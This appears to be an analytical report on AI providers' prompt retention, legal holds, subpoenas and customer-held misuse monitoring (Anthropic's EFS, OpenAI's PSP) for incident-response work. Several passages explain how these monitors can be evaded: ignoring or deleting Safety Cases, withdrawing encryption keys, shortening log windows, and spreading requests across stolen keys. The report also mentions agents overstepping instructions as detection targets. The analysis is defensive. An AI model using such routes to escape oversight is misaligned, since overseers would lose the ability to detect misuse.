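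HIPAA requires the American hospital to have a business associate agreement with the firm, and the firm needs one with the AI provider if the analyst sends it patients' names. Under 45 CFR 164.504(e), these agreements must limit how the supplier uses the data and require it to return or destroy the data when the agreement ends, if feasible. They may also let the supplier use patient data for its own "proper management and administration". A provider could argue that this includes misuse monitoring, so HIPAA is more permissive than the GDPR on this point.

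Zero data retention doesn't remove the need for a business associate agreement under HIPAA. The law has an exception for companies that merely carry data, such as couriers, but the US health department interprets it narrowly, and a model does more than carry the text. In its cloud computing guidance, the department also treats a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate, even if the company doesn't have the decryption key.

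An agreement covering patient data doesn't guarantee that nobody will read it. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum send patient data through eligible services even when it retains the content, including on accounts under Safety Retention, where its staff may read what the classifiers flag. The addendum does not cover web searches with live internet access. If an analyst lets the model search online for a file name that contains a patient's name, the addendum doesn't cover that search, even though it permitted the upload.

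### Whether any AI law requires stored prompts

The main AI laws require companies to manage risks and report incidents, but they do not require general storage of customers' text. A provider would have a much stronger answer to the privacy objections if a law required it to keep prompts.

| Law | Main duty | Does it require stored prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and track, document and report serious incidents | No, though records of an incident may include some |
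| EU code of practice for these models | Signatories monitor released models and keep incident records for at least five years | No, with the same qualification |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months | Not as such, and malware analysis is not on the Act's high-risk list |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
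| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| US child-protection law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material and preserve what they report for one year | Yes, but only the reported material |

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose this risk. A company can use the voluntary code of practice to show that it complies with the Act. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the code gives the company two days to make an initial report. It would be hard to make that report without some record of what the model did.

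Anthropic could therefore argue that retention helps it meet its duties under Article 55. This argument is fair for preserving a conversation once there are signs of an attack, but weaker for storing every customer's prompts in case an attack is discovered later. The state laws support the argument even less. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most ransomware attacks on a single hospital would fall far below both thresholds.

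The child-protection law is the only one in the table that expressly requires a company to preserve users' content. Companies must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. The law is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even for customers with zero data retention. An incident-response analyst is unlikely to encounter the rule while studying ransomware, but might when using the model to sort files from an employee's seized laptop.

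*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that Congress was considering in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers concern the models rather than customers' prompts, but the new regulator might still ask for logs after an incident, so security firms have a reason to seek an explicit limit on what it can require.

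There is no general duty to retain logs, so a provider that keeps them for 30 days does so by choice and cannot justify them under Article 28 as storage that EU law requires.

### When a lawsuit stops deletion

American courts can stop a provider from deleting a log, even if no law required the provider to create it. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a legal hold is the instruction to stop deleting it. The hospital's lawyers expected lawsuits from the start, so its duty to preserve evidence began before the analyst started using the model. Privilege may later let the hospital withhold the draft notes, but it still has to keep them.

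Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets an opponent request documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Some courts define control as the legal right to obtain a document, while others, including courts in New York, define it as the practical ability to get one. The firm's copy of the analyst's conversations is probably within the hospital's control, because the firm works for the hospital's lawyers. The provider's misuse log is less likely to be, since a customer normally can't retrieve it on demand.

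Under Rule 37(e), a court can act if a party loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, apply only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Using a model with zero data retention is not misconduct in itself, but the firm should save the analyst's conversations in its own system. Otherwise, the hospital may have to explain to a judge why the only copy was lost after the lawsuit became likely.

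A hold can also come from a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the hospital, as OpenAI's customers discovered in 2025.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they worried that users' deletions were destroying it. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order in May 2025 that required OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

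OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as companies using the API without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. API customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. The order would have frozen the client data of an incident-response firm on OpenAI's standard API terms, although neither the firm nor its clients had any part in the dispute.

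OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* reports that the judge let OpenAI return to its usual deletion schedule but told it to keep the logs it had saved under the earlier order. OpenAI described the remaining data as limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

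The order came in May, but the saved data begins in April, probably because OpenAI still had the previous 30 days of logs. A short retention period therefore limits how far back a hold can reach, but not how much the provider keeps after the hold begins.

The publishers then sought to read some of the chats. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and produce only those, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

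The sample covered by this production order came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill says it excluded temporary and deleted chats. According to OpenAI, it also excluded API customers and business, Enterprise and Edu accounts. API customers without zero data retention were therefore subject to the preservation order but not to the production order.

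| Type of account | 2025 preservation order | 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Could be in the sample |
| Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Not included |
| Enterprise and Edu | Not covered | Not included |
| API, standard terms | Covered | Not included |
| API, zero data retention | Not covered | Not included |

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), from the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the order, which required a procedure for removing identifying details from these logs too.

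In a July motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accused OpenAI of mischaracterising collections of output logs that were already searchable and stripped of identifying details. They argued that this had forced them to accept the sample of 20 million. This is only the publishers' account, but it suggests that customers should also ask a provider what happens to any de-identified copies of their logs.

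Removing names would protect the hospital less than it protects most ChatGPT users, because a conversation about a children's hospital with a particular brand of backup software and a ransomware attack in a particular week might identify the hospital without naming it. OpenAI said it would also remove other personal details, passwords and other sensitive information, but Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thorough the process was. The court's confidentiality order protected the chats by limiting who could see them, but the hospital would have had no say in its terms.

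In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. The exemption for zero data retention supports the practical part of his argument, since customers whose text OpenAI never stored had no records at risk. Providers can still argue that they need to keep some records to detect attacks.

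A court could also order a provider with zero data retention to start keeping data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal magistrate judge in California ordered a file-sharing search site to keep data that passed through its servers' temporary memory, even though the site had chosen not to log it. Film studios needed that data to prove their case against the site itself. A judge would have less reason to order an AI provider to keep a few security firms' prompts, but the provider can't promise that no court will.

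### Subpoenas and warrants

A litigant can subpoena a provider that isn't part of the lawsuit. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store messages for the public from giving their contents to private litigants, even under subpoena. It was written for services like email, and courts don't appear to have settled whether it covers conversations with an AI model. If it does, the patients' lawyers would have to get the analyst's prompts from the firm or the hospital. Otherwise, they could ask the provider directly, and the hospital might have to argue privilege or relevance to stop them.

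Under the U.S. Stored Communications Act, police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored messages, but they can get basic account information with a subpoena. While they seek a warrant, they can require a company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval.

If a thief steals an incident-response firm's API key and uses it to attack a retailer, police will want the logs for the firm's account, even though the firm is a victim. Those logs contain both the thief's prompts and the firm's work for a hospital client. A well-drafted warrant would cover only the dates and activity connected with the theft, but the AI provider might be unable to separate the thief's prompts from the firm's without reading both.

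A security firm may not learn of a law-enforcement request for its data in time to object. In its current data processing addendum, OpenAI promises to tell customers about binding requests when the law permits. Anthropic's addendum has no such clause, but it incorporates the EU's standard transfer clauses, which contain a similar duty for European data. A US court can forbid a provider to notify its customer, and such an order would override both commitments.

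Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that a provider controls wherever it is stored, including in Europe. Article 48 of the GDPR makes a foreign court's order to hand over data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though the GDPR may allow the transfer on other grounds. A provider could therefore face an American order to disclose the Dublin hospital's logs and a European objection to doing so.

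### How quickly the stored total grows

Suppose an incident-response firm sends 2,000 prompts a day. Under a 30-day rule, the provider has 60,000 of them at any time, because it deletes the oldest 2,000 each day as another 2,000 arrive. If a hold stops deletion, the total grows by 2,000 a day. After *h* days it is:

2,000 × (30 + *h*)

OpenAI's preservation duty lasted about 136 days if it began with the order of May 13, 2025. The table applies that period and a one-year hold to the firm. It also includes an account under no hold, with 5% of its prompts flagged and kept for two years. The 5% is invented.

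| Situation | Calculation | Prompts stored |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day deletion | 2,000 × 30 | 60,000 |
| After a 136-day hold | 2,000 × 166 | 332,000 |
| After a one-year hold | 2,000 × 395 | 790,000 |
| No hold, 5% flagged and kept for two years | (1,900 × 30) + (100 × 730) | 130,000 |

If the court ended the hold but required the provider to keep what it had already saved, the total would rise to 392,000 prompts instead of returning to 60,000. The provider would keep the 332,000 saved prompts and build up a new 30-day log of 60,000.

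Flags can add as much to the stored data as lawsuits can, as the last row shows. If 5% of prompts were flagged, the flagged prompts kept long-term would eventually outnumber the ordinary ones. At 30%, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example about defenders, the provider would hold 480,000 prompts after two years, more than with the 136-day hold. That rate may be far too high for a real account, but the firm can't check unless the provider tells it how many of the firm's prompts have been flagged.

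As the log grows, it also exposes more clients. If the firm takes on five new clients a month, an ordinary 30-day log covers about five recent investigations, plus any older ones still in progress. After a 136-day hold, the log covers about 28. A subpoena, a stolen password or a mistake by the provider's staff could then expose clients whose cases ended months ago and who believe their files have been deleted.

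The firm can't prevent a court from freezing a provider's log, so it shouldn't promise clients that everything will be deleted after 30 days. It can promise to use only services with that deletion schedule, state the exceptions for flags and court orders, and tell a client when it learns that one applies. The hospital may reasonably want more than notice for the draft notes and the patients' names, and insist that the provider never hold that text.

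## Monitoring logs that the customer holds

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced misuse monitoring that lets the customer keep the log. Prompts and outputs are stored where the customer controls them, and the provider's software searches them for signs of an attack without the provider's staff reading them. When a hospital hires an incident-response firm, the firm is normally the customer, so the log is held by a company the hospital hired instead of an AI provider it never chose.

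### How Anthropic's system handles a request

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 as an alternative to its June retention rule, and opened a public beta in late November. Customers can turn on each of its three controls separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and review by software alone. If a firm turned on only the encryption, the hospital's text would still be stored with Anthropic.

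Suppose the firm set up all three before the hospital called. The analyst sends the log extracts to a covered model, and Anthropic's live classifiers check the request while the model answers. The prompt and answer, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, then go to the firm's storage. They pass through the provider's systems on the way, but according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

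The firm's access rules, audit log and encryption key apply to the stored text. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer creates the key with AWS, Google or Microsoft and can replace it, audit its use or remove Anthropic's access.

Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of this traffic, in which old requests drop out as new ones arrive. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also detect an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into a database it wasn't told to open.

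When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The firm can collect the case from its own storage or through an API and feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. A case presumably identifies the account, the time and the type of activity, since the firm's staff have to find the conversations themselves.

Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run its hosted agents, which closes two gaps in ordinary zero data retention (ZDR). Using a customer key with a covered model also turns off structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read. File uploads and code containers are as risky as they are under ordinary ZDR, because the API may accept them even though EFS does not cover them.

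On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms where EFS is available, but in November AWS still described customer-supplied storage and keys there as planned. A firm should rely on AWS's account, because AWS runs that service. The firm should also apply for EFS well before it needs it, since Anthropic warns in the application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that applying does not guarantee access.

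### Does Anthropic learn of a flag?

Anthropic says that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". This means the customer receives the Safety Case, but Anthropic's software could still notify the company by sending a count or a label, without showing any employee a prompt. If Anthropic also runs the API through which customers collect their cases, its servers must handle those cases at some point.

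Anthropic very probably learns when a single request triggers a live classifier. It keeps classifier results under its older zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, and it says of its interim ZDR offer that its enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic". Its public descriptions don't make clear whether it also learns of patterns that the software finds in a customer's log. On Bedrock, AWS would be more likely than Anthropic to receive this information.

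If Anthropic receives nothing from the log, it cannot suspend the firm's account over a mistaken flag, but a thief using the firm's key could continue until someone at the firm opened the case. If Anthropic receives a label, the firm may have to defend itself. The firm should get a written answer on what information leaves the log and what Anthropic may do with it.

It also needs an answer on whether Anthropic can keep flagged text under EFS. Anthropic expressly applies its two-year exception for such text to the older ZDR arrangement and to its health-data configuration. It calls EFS a form of ZDR too, so the exception may also apply there. If the exception covers only text that live classifiers catch before the transfer, it is compatible with the promise to keep no copies. For a firm that analyses malware, however, that text could include much of the most sensitive material, so the contract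 should rule out the exception.

### OpenAI's two storage options

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19. The system looks for patterns across related requests, including repeated attempts to get around safeguards and agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop. According to The Next Web, it is for eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT users.

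Under the first option, ZDR with PSP, the customer must supply storage it controls and meet further technical requirements. Under the second, Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs and says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. OpenAI might store little of an ordinary company's traffic this way, but most of the hospital job if the firm's malware work constantly triggers classifiers.

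It is not entirely clear who can decrypt those logs. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content on its servers and that its staff would have no copy. Its current documentation excludes the logs from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception would have little effect if only the customer could decrypt the text. It may cover only images that could show child sexual abuse, or some customers on Private Retention may not have their own keys. A firm should find out which explanation is correct before it accepts the second option. The documentation refers readers to Appendix A of the PSP technical white paper for more detail.

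When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and can share information with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate confirmed abuse.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said that under this arrangement the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He contrasted it with the approach of Anthropic, which at that point wanted enough content to investigate cases itself. EFS, announced about a week later, removed most of that difference.

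| | Anthropic's EFS, all controls on | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, which controls the storage | The customer, according to the August preview |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of prompts and outputs | Related prompts and outputs | Flagged content and a sample of requests, at least |
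| Who sees a flag | The customer; unclear whether Anthropic gets a notice | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The same |
| Who reviews the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The same, unless the law requires OpenAI to review it |
| Who can suspend the account | Anthropic, or the cloud company running the service | OpenAI | OpenAI |
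| Who pays | No charge from Anthropic; the customer pays its cloud company | The customer supplies the storage | No separate price announced in August |
| Supported clouds | AWS and Google, with Microsoft to follow; AWS still calls customer storage on Bedrock a plan | None named in the August preview | OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| What overrides the promise | Legal duties and possibly the two-year rule for flagged text | Possible child-abuse images; OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a model after written notice | Legal duties and possible child-abuse images; OpenAI can impose Safety Retention after written notice |

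### The provider's software still reads the text

A client that forbids its investigator from sharing files with any third party has the same objection to these systems as to a provider's own log, because the model reads the hospital's text to answer the question and monitoring software reads it again to look for misuse. As The Stack noted when Anthropic announced EFS, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

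The software may not run where the text is stored. Anthropic tells customers that their cloud company will bill them for reading the data and moving it out of storage, which suggests that in some setups the software copies text out of the firm's account and analyses it elsewhere. If the hospital's contract requires data to stay in a named place, the firm needs to know where the software analyses the text as well as where the log is stored.

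The providers reply that no employee sees the text, and Anthropic adds that it does not use the text to train models or classifiers. These are good assurances for a client who fears that a stranger will read a patient's name. They are weaker for a client whose contract allows its files to be used only for its own case, because the provider still scans them partly to protect other people. In Europe, that purpose might still make the provider a data controller.

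Customers also have limited ways to check the promise. Gogia considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible, because security tools have worked from derived indicators for a generation, but thought verification was the hard part. The firm's own records can show when software opened the log or used the key, but not what it then did with the text. A technical paper explaining the design can't prove that the running software follows it.

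Tetali leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he lists software updates and trust boundaries among the challenges for this kind of system. For example, an auditor might approve the monitor in October, and the provider might replace it in December. Tetali proposes hardware that isolates data and can prove which software is running, but neither company promises this in its announcement.

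Outside opinions so far are about the system's design rather than its performance. In August, Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS that privacy-preserving monitoring could make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, depending on how companies implement it and what regulators say. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, who says EFS gives the bank exactly what it asked for. Wells Fargo helped shape the system, so his comment is good evidence that EFS suits a large bank, but it doesn't indicate how many attacks EFS catches.

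### When the customer reviews its own alerts

EFS sends the alert to the organisation whose account triggered it. If a security firm's owner is using the account for extortion, the owner can read the Safety Case and do nothing. If a single employee is responsible, that employee may also be the one who receives the cases. Anthropic has described a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were doing, so it has reason to expect some dishonest customers.

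Anthropic decides which customers are eligible, and its live classifiers still block the most obvious misuse. These safeguards are weakest against the attacks EFS is meant to catch, in which an approved customer sends requests that individually look harmless. OpenAI's design is stronger against such attacks because OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity even if a dishonest customer ignores its own copy.

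A thief who has only the firm's API key can send prompts but normally cannot open the firm's cloud storage, so the Safety Cases would still reach the firm. That would help with thefts like the one by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. But an intruder who controls the firm's whole cloud account could delete the cases and read the log, which might contain every current client's secrets.

The firm can reduce both risks by copying Safety Cases immediately to a separate system with different administrators and giving them to a manager who does not work on the flagged case. OpenAI also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so a thief who stole the firm's key would still need to send requests through the firm's network.

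Keeping customers' logs separate may also make it harder to detect attacks that use several customers' accounts. The hacktivist who rotated requests among stolen keys in spring 2026 would have left evidence of only part of the campaign in each victim's log. Neither company's announcement explains whether its software is allowed to compare different customers' logs. OpenAI could notice similar alerts from several accounts at about the same time, although the alerts' category and severity would be weak evidence of a connection. Anthropic could do the same only if it receives some notice of each flag.

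### Withdrawn keys and deleted logs

A customer that controls the log's encryption key can stop the monitoring software from reading the log. Anthropic warns that it cannot recover the data if a customer deletes its key. Deleting the key is equally useful to a client that wants its files gone and to an intruder who wants no record.

A provider could refuse requests whenever its software can't read the log. Anthropic already rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from workspaces without an approved retention setting, so a similar check for EFS seems feasible. But if a cloud outage or an administrator's mistake cut off the key during the hospital's investigation, the analyst would lose access to the model. The provider could allow a few hours to restore access and rely on live classifiers alone in the meantime.

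Deletion is harder to police because a careful firm is supposed to delete client material. The Stack reports that EFS customers can store the data under their own retention policies, and Anthropic's announcement gives no minimum length for the rolling window. Suppose an attacker asks one revealing question a week. A 30-day log contains four or five of those questions, but a seven-day log contains only one, so the monitor can't link it to the others. The monitor could keep short records of suspicious requests after the firm deletes the text, but the firm would then need to know what those records contain and where they are stored.

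### Judging a flag without the evidence

OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend the firm based on two words, such as "malware, high". In the earlier hypothetical example, defenders' work raised about 3,000 false flags for at most one real case. A provider that suspended accounts based on these flags would almost always punish an innocent firm, but it would gain nothing from collecting flags it ignored.

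The provider can improve on those odds without reading the text, because it knows whether the firm has trusted access, how long the firm has been a customer and whether the requests came from the firm's usual network. OpenAI also says the new signal is similar to those its existing systems produce, so its staff have some practice in deciding on this kind of evidence. This helps little when a thief or a dishonest employee works from inside a vetted firm, because the account looks normal.

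The customer then has to explain itself. Sharing information is voluntary in OpenAI's design, but a firm that might lose its best analysis tool during a ransomware attack isn't in a strong position to refuse. It could start by confirming that a client has authorised the work, then offer a redacted description of the task. It should ask the hospital's lawyers about sending excerpts only if that fails, because of the risk of waiver. Tetali lists appeals among the challenges for privacy-preserving systems, and this case shows why, since each detail a customer reveals to clear its name weakens the protection that the original restriction gave its client.

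If AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may email questions to the address on the customer's account, and it can suspend customers who do not reply. The deadline may be a bigger problem than what to say, because nobody at the firm may be reading that mailbox during the first two days at the hospital. One person should be responsible for checking it and replying, with a short statement that the lawyers have approved in advance.

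The firm's own staff also have to do the reviewing that a provider's staff would have done. If each of 50 analysts has 20 sessions a month and 30% of sessions raise flags, the firm has 300 sessions to check. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a month. EFS may produce far fewer cases, because it looks for patterns rather than single alarming requests, but the firm will need a trained reviewer either way. Gogia said that ZDR relocates the forensic burden instead of removing it. He also cautioned that PSP is not a forensic record for the customer, so the firm shouldn't assume that the monitoring log can replace its own case notes.

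### When the customer is an investigator

A bank that uses EFS mostly stores data it was already responsible for, but an incident-response firm would store data from its clients, such as a hospital, a law firm and perhaps two competing retailers. When a provider promises that data stays in "the customer's environment", the hospital may wrongly assume that this means its own environment, when the customer is the incident-response firm.

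It's also uncertain whether EFS covers client work. Anthropic limits its interim ZDR offer to a customer's own internal applications, but its EFS announcement does not repeat that limit. The announcement quotes a partner at a professional-services firm who expects to use the system on highly sensitive client work. Anthropic is also working to support third-party products that serve eligible customers. These signs suggest that EFS may cover client work, but an incident-response firm should still ask for written confirmation.

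Keeping several clients' records in one log would cause problems even if nobody misused it. If the hospital asked the firm to destroy its files, the firm would have to find them among other clients' records. An analyst on one case could open another client's draft findings. A manager checking a Safety Case might read about a retailer whose contract allows only its own investigation team to see its files.

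The hospital could hold the log, which would make the promise about the customer's environment true for the hospital too. That may suit a large organisation that sets up the account before an attack. Setting it up on the first night of an investigation is a bad idea, because the intruders may control the hospital's cloud account and could read the log to learn how much the investigators know. Trusted access may be another obstacle, because OpenAI doesn't let a firm extend Daybreak to its clients.

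### Giving each client a separate log

Most firms would do better to hold the logs themselves and keep those from each engagement separate. Anthropic attaches customer keys to a workspace, a division of an account with its own settings, and lets customers use covered models in a workspace on EFS. OpenAI lets customers choose retention controls for each project. A firm can therefore open a new workspace or project for every client, although it should check whether each one can write to its own storage.

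| Stage | What the firm does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first prompt | Creates a workspace or project, turns on its key and storage, and waits for the settings to take effect | Anthropic's customer keys protect only data written after the firm enables them |
| Naming | Uses a case number instead of the hospital's name | The provider may see workspace names as ordinary account data |
| During the work | Gives access to the case team and one approved reviewer of flags | Other analysts have no need to see the hospital's material |
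| Every day | Deletes text older than the agreed limit, unless a legal hold applies | The log does not grow with the length of the investigation |
| At the end | Checks for legal holds, deletes the log and then destroys its key | Any forgotten encrypted copy becomes unreadable |

The first step needs care because a mistake there can't be fixed later. When a customer turns on its own key, Anthropic does not re-encrypt older data, which stays under Anthropic's keys. An administrator must also check the identity the firm is granting access to, since an attacker could supply a false one. On a busy night, it would be safer to use an empty workspace that the firm had already prepared and tested.

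Destroying the key is a quick way to make the backup copies unreadable, as long as the firm used that key only for the hospital's logs. If ten clients shared the key, destroying it would also make the other nine clients' logs unreadable. Before destroying it, the firm should save any findings the hospital still needs.

The log's retention period is a compromise between client confidentiality and monitoring. Thirty days is a sensible starting point because it matches Anthropic's minimum for text it stores itself. If the hospital wanted seven days, the firm would need to ask the provider whether the monitoring would still work and the account would remain eligible. The firm should then put the agreed period in its contract with the hospital, along with the name of the provider whose software reads the log.

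In Europe, the hospital's instructions would have to cover this storage too, because keeping patients' names for an AI provider's monitoring serves a different purpose from investigating the breach. If the firm kept the log without the hospital's agreement after the job ended, it could have the same controller problem that providers have with their own logs.

Separate workspaces also make misuse easier to spot. In a shared account, a thief asking about a French retailer could pass for an analyst on another case, but no analyst would have reason to ask about that retailer in the hospital's workspace. The firm's reviewer can compare a flag with one letter of authorisation instead of a list of all current clients, and can revoke a stolen key without stopping work on the other investigations.

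### Who can demand the log

The hospital's opponents can obtain the log more easily if it is moved to the firm, because a court is more likely to find that the hospital controls a copy held by the firm than one held by a provider. The patients' lawyers could also subpoena the firm directly.

How much the monitoring log adds to the hospital's exposure depends on what else the firm keeps. A careful firm already saves the analyst's conversations for the lawyers, so the log is mostly a second copy. If the original draft notes are privileged, the same text in the log should normally be privileged too, unless the software's access has waived the protection. The log adds more risk if the firm otherwise saves only its final report. It could contain abandoned theories, questions the analyst never mentioned to the lawyers, and a mistaken first guess about the cause.

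A legal hold may also interrupt the deletion schedule. The hospital expected lawsuits from the first day, so the firm can't automatically let the log expire after 30 days. If the firm has a complete copy of the conversations elsewhere, the lawyers may decide that it can delete the log without losing evidence. They should make that decision before deletion begins and record the reason. Otherwise the firm must pause deletion for the hospital's workspace, which it can do without pausing it for other workspaces if it has kept their logs separate.

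A lawsuit involving a different client could expose the hospital's data. If a retailer's customers sued and demanded the firm's records, a firm with a shared log would have to search the hospital's material to find the relevant entries. The hospital would have to trust the firm, and perhaps a court-appointed expert, to remove its data. With separate logs, the firm could respond without opening the hospital's log.

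The provider would have much less to hand over. If the customer held all the prompts, OpenAI would have none to preserve under an order like the one in the *New York Times* case, though it might have alert categories and severities. An opponent might argue that the provider still controls the log because its software can read it, particularly in courts that judge control by practical ability. The customer's power to withdraw the key is a good counterargument.

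OpenAI's second storage option is less helpful here because OpenAI keeps the encrypted text on its own servers. A court could order OpenAI to preserve those files and the firm to supply the key. If the firm destroyed the key after a lawsuit became likely, a judge could treat that as destroying the documents.

Safety Cases and PSP alerts would themselves be new evidence. A Safety Case contains no prompts, but it could show that an AI provider's software flagged the hospital's investigator as a possible attacker on the weekend of the breach, and the patients' lawyers would want to know why. A privilege claim over the flag would be weak because software generated it for security reasons, and a claim over the firm's routine note clearing the flag would also be weak. The reviewer should therefore assume that the patients' lawyers will read the note. It should state who authorised the work, what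 type of activity raised the flag and why that activity was legitimate, and it should leave out the draft findings.

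## Other ways to monitor use without exposing client material

Customer-held logs keep the hospital's text away from the provider's staff, but the provider's software still reads all of it. The firm can reduce that exposure by sending less text. The provider can store less of it, run its monitor inside hardware that outsiders can check, or pass flagged text to a neutral reviewer. The firm can also run a model itself, without the provider.

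### Removing identifiers before sending

To redact a document, software on the firm's own machines replaces names, passwords and addresses with placeholders and sends only the altered text to the model. The firm keeps a table that links placeholders to originals and uses it to put the names back into the answer.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that marks private information in text. OpenAI says the model can run locally, so the unfiltered text never has to leave the firm's computers. It sorts each token (a word or part of one) into one of eight categories or none. The categories cover people, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, account numbers, private web or IP addresses, and secrets such as passwords.

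OpenAI (2026) reports that the filter found 98% of the identifying tokens in a public benchmark of synthetic personal data, and that 94% of the tokens it marked were correct. In code files, it found 96.5% of the tokens in real credentials, but a quarter of what it marked as secret was not secret. Accuracy fell when OpenAI removed the words that explain what an identifier is. The table shows the share of tokens the filter found in short synthetic examples, with and without a phrase such as "this is my home landline number".

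| Category | No explanation | Explanation before | Explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Private web or IP address | 83.5% | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Password or other secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Postal address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |

A stolen password in a ransomware configuration may be labeled or may be one string in a bare list. The filter could miss close to two-thirds of unlabeled passwords. Even at the best detection rate, 98%, the filter would let 100 identifiers reach the provider if the hospital's log extracts contained 5,000.

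Training the filter on documents like the firm's own makes it much more accurate. On a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, it at first found 80% of the identifying tokens, and only 41% of what it marked was correct, partly because that dataset counts only the questioner's details as personal. After OpenAI trained it on a tenth of the examples, both figures rose to 96%. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), by the redaction company Tonic.ai, also argues that detection needs real data. Tonic.ai sells a competing service, but OpenAI itself recommends human review for medical and legal text.

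None of the eight categories covers hostnames. The filter may keep a name such as RAD-WS-014 because it identifies a machine, but a reader can infer from it that the victim has a radiology department. The firm can solve this for the logs by searching them for every name on the hospital's own list of machines.

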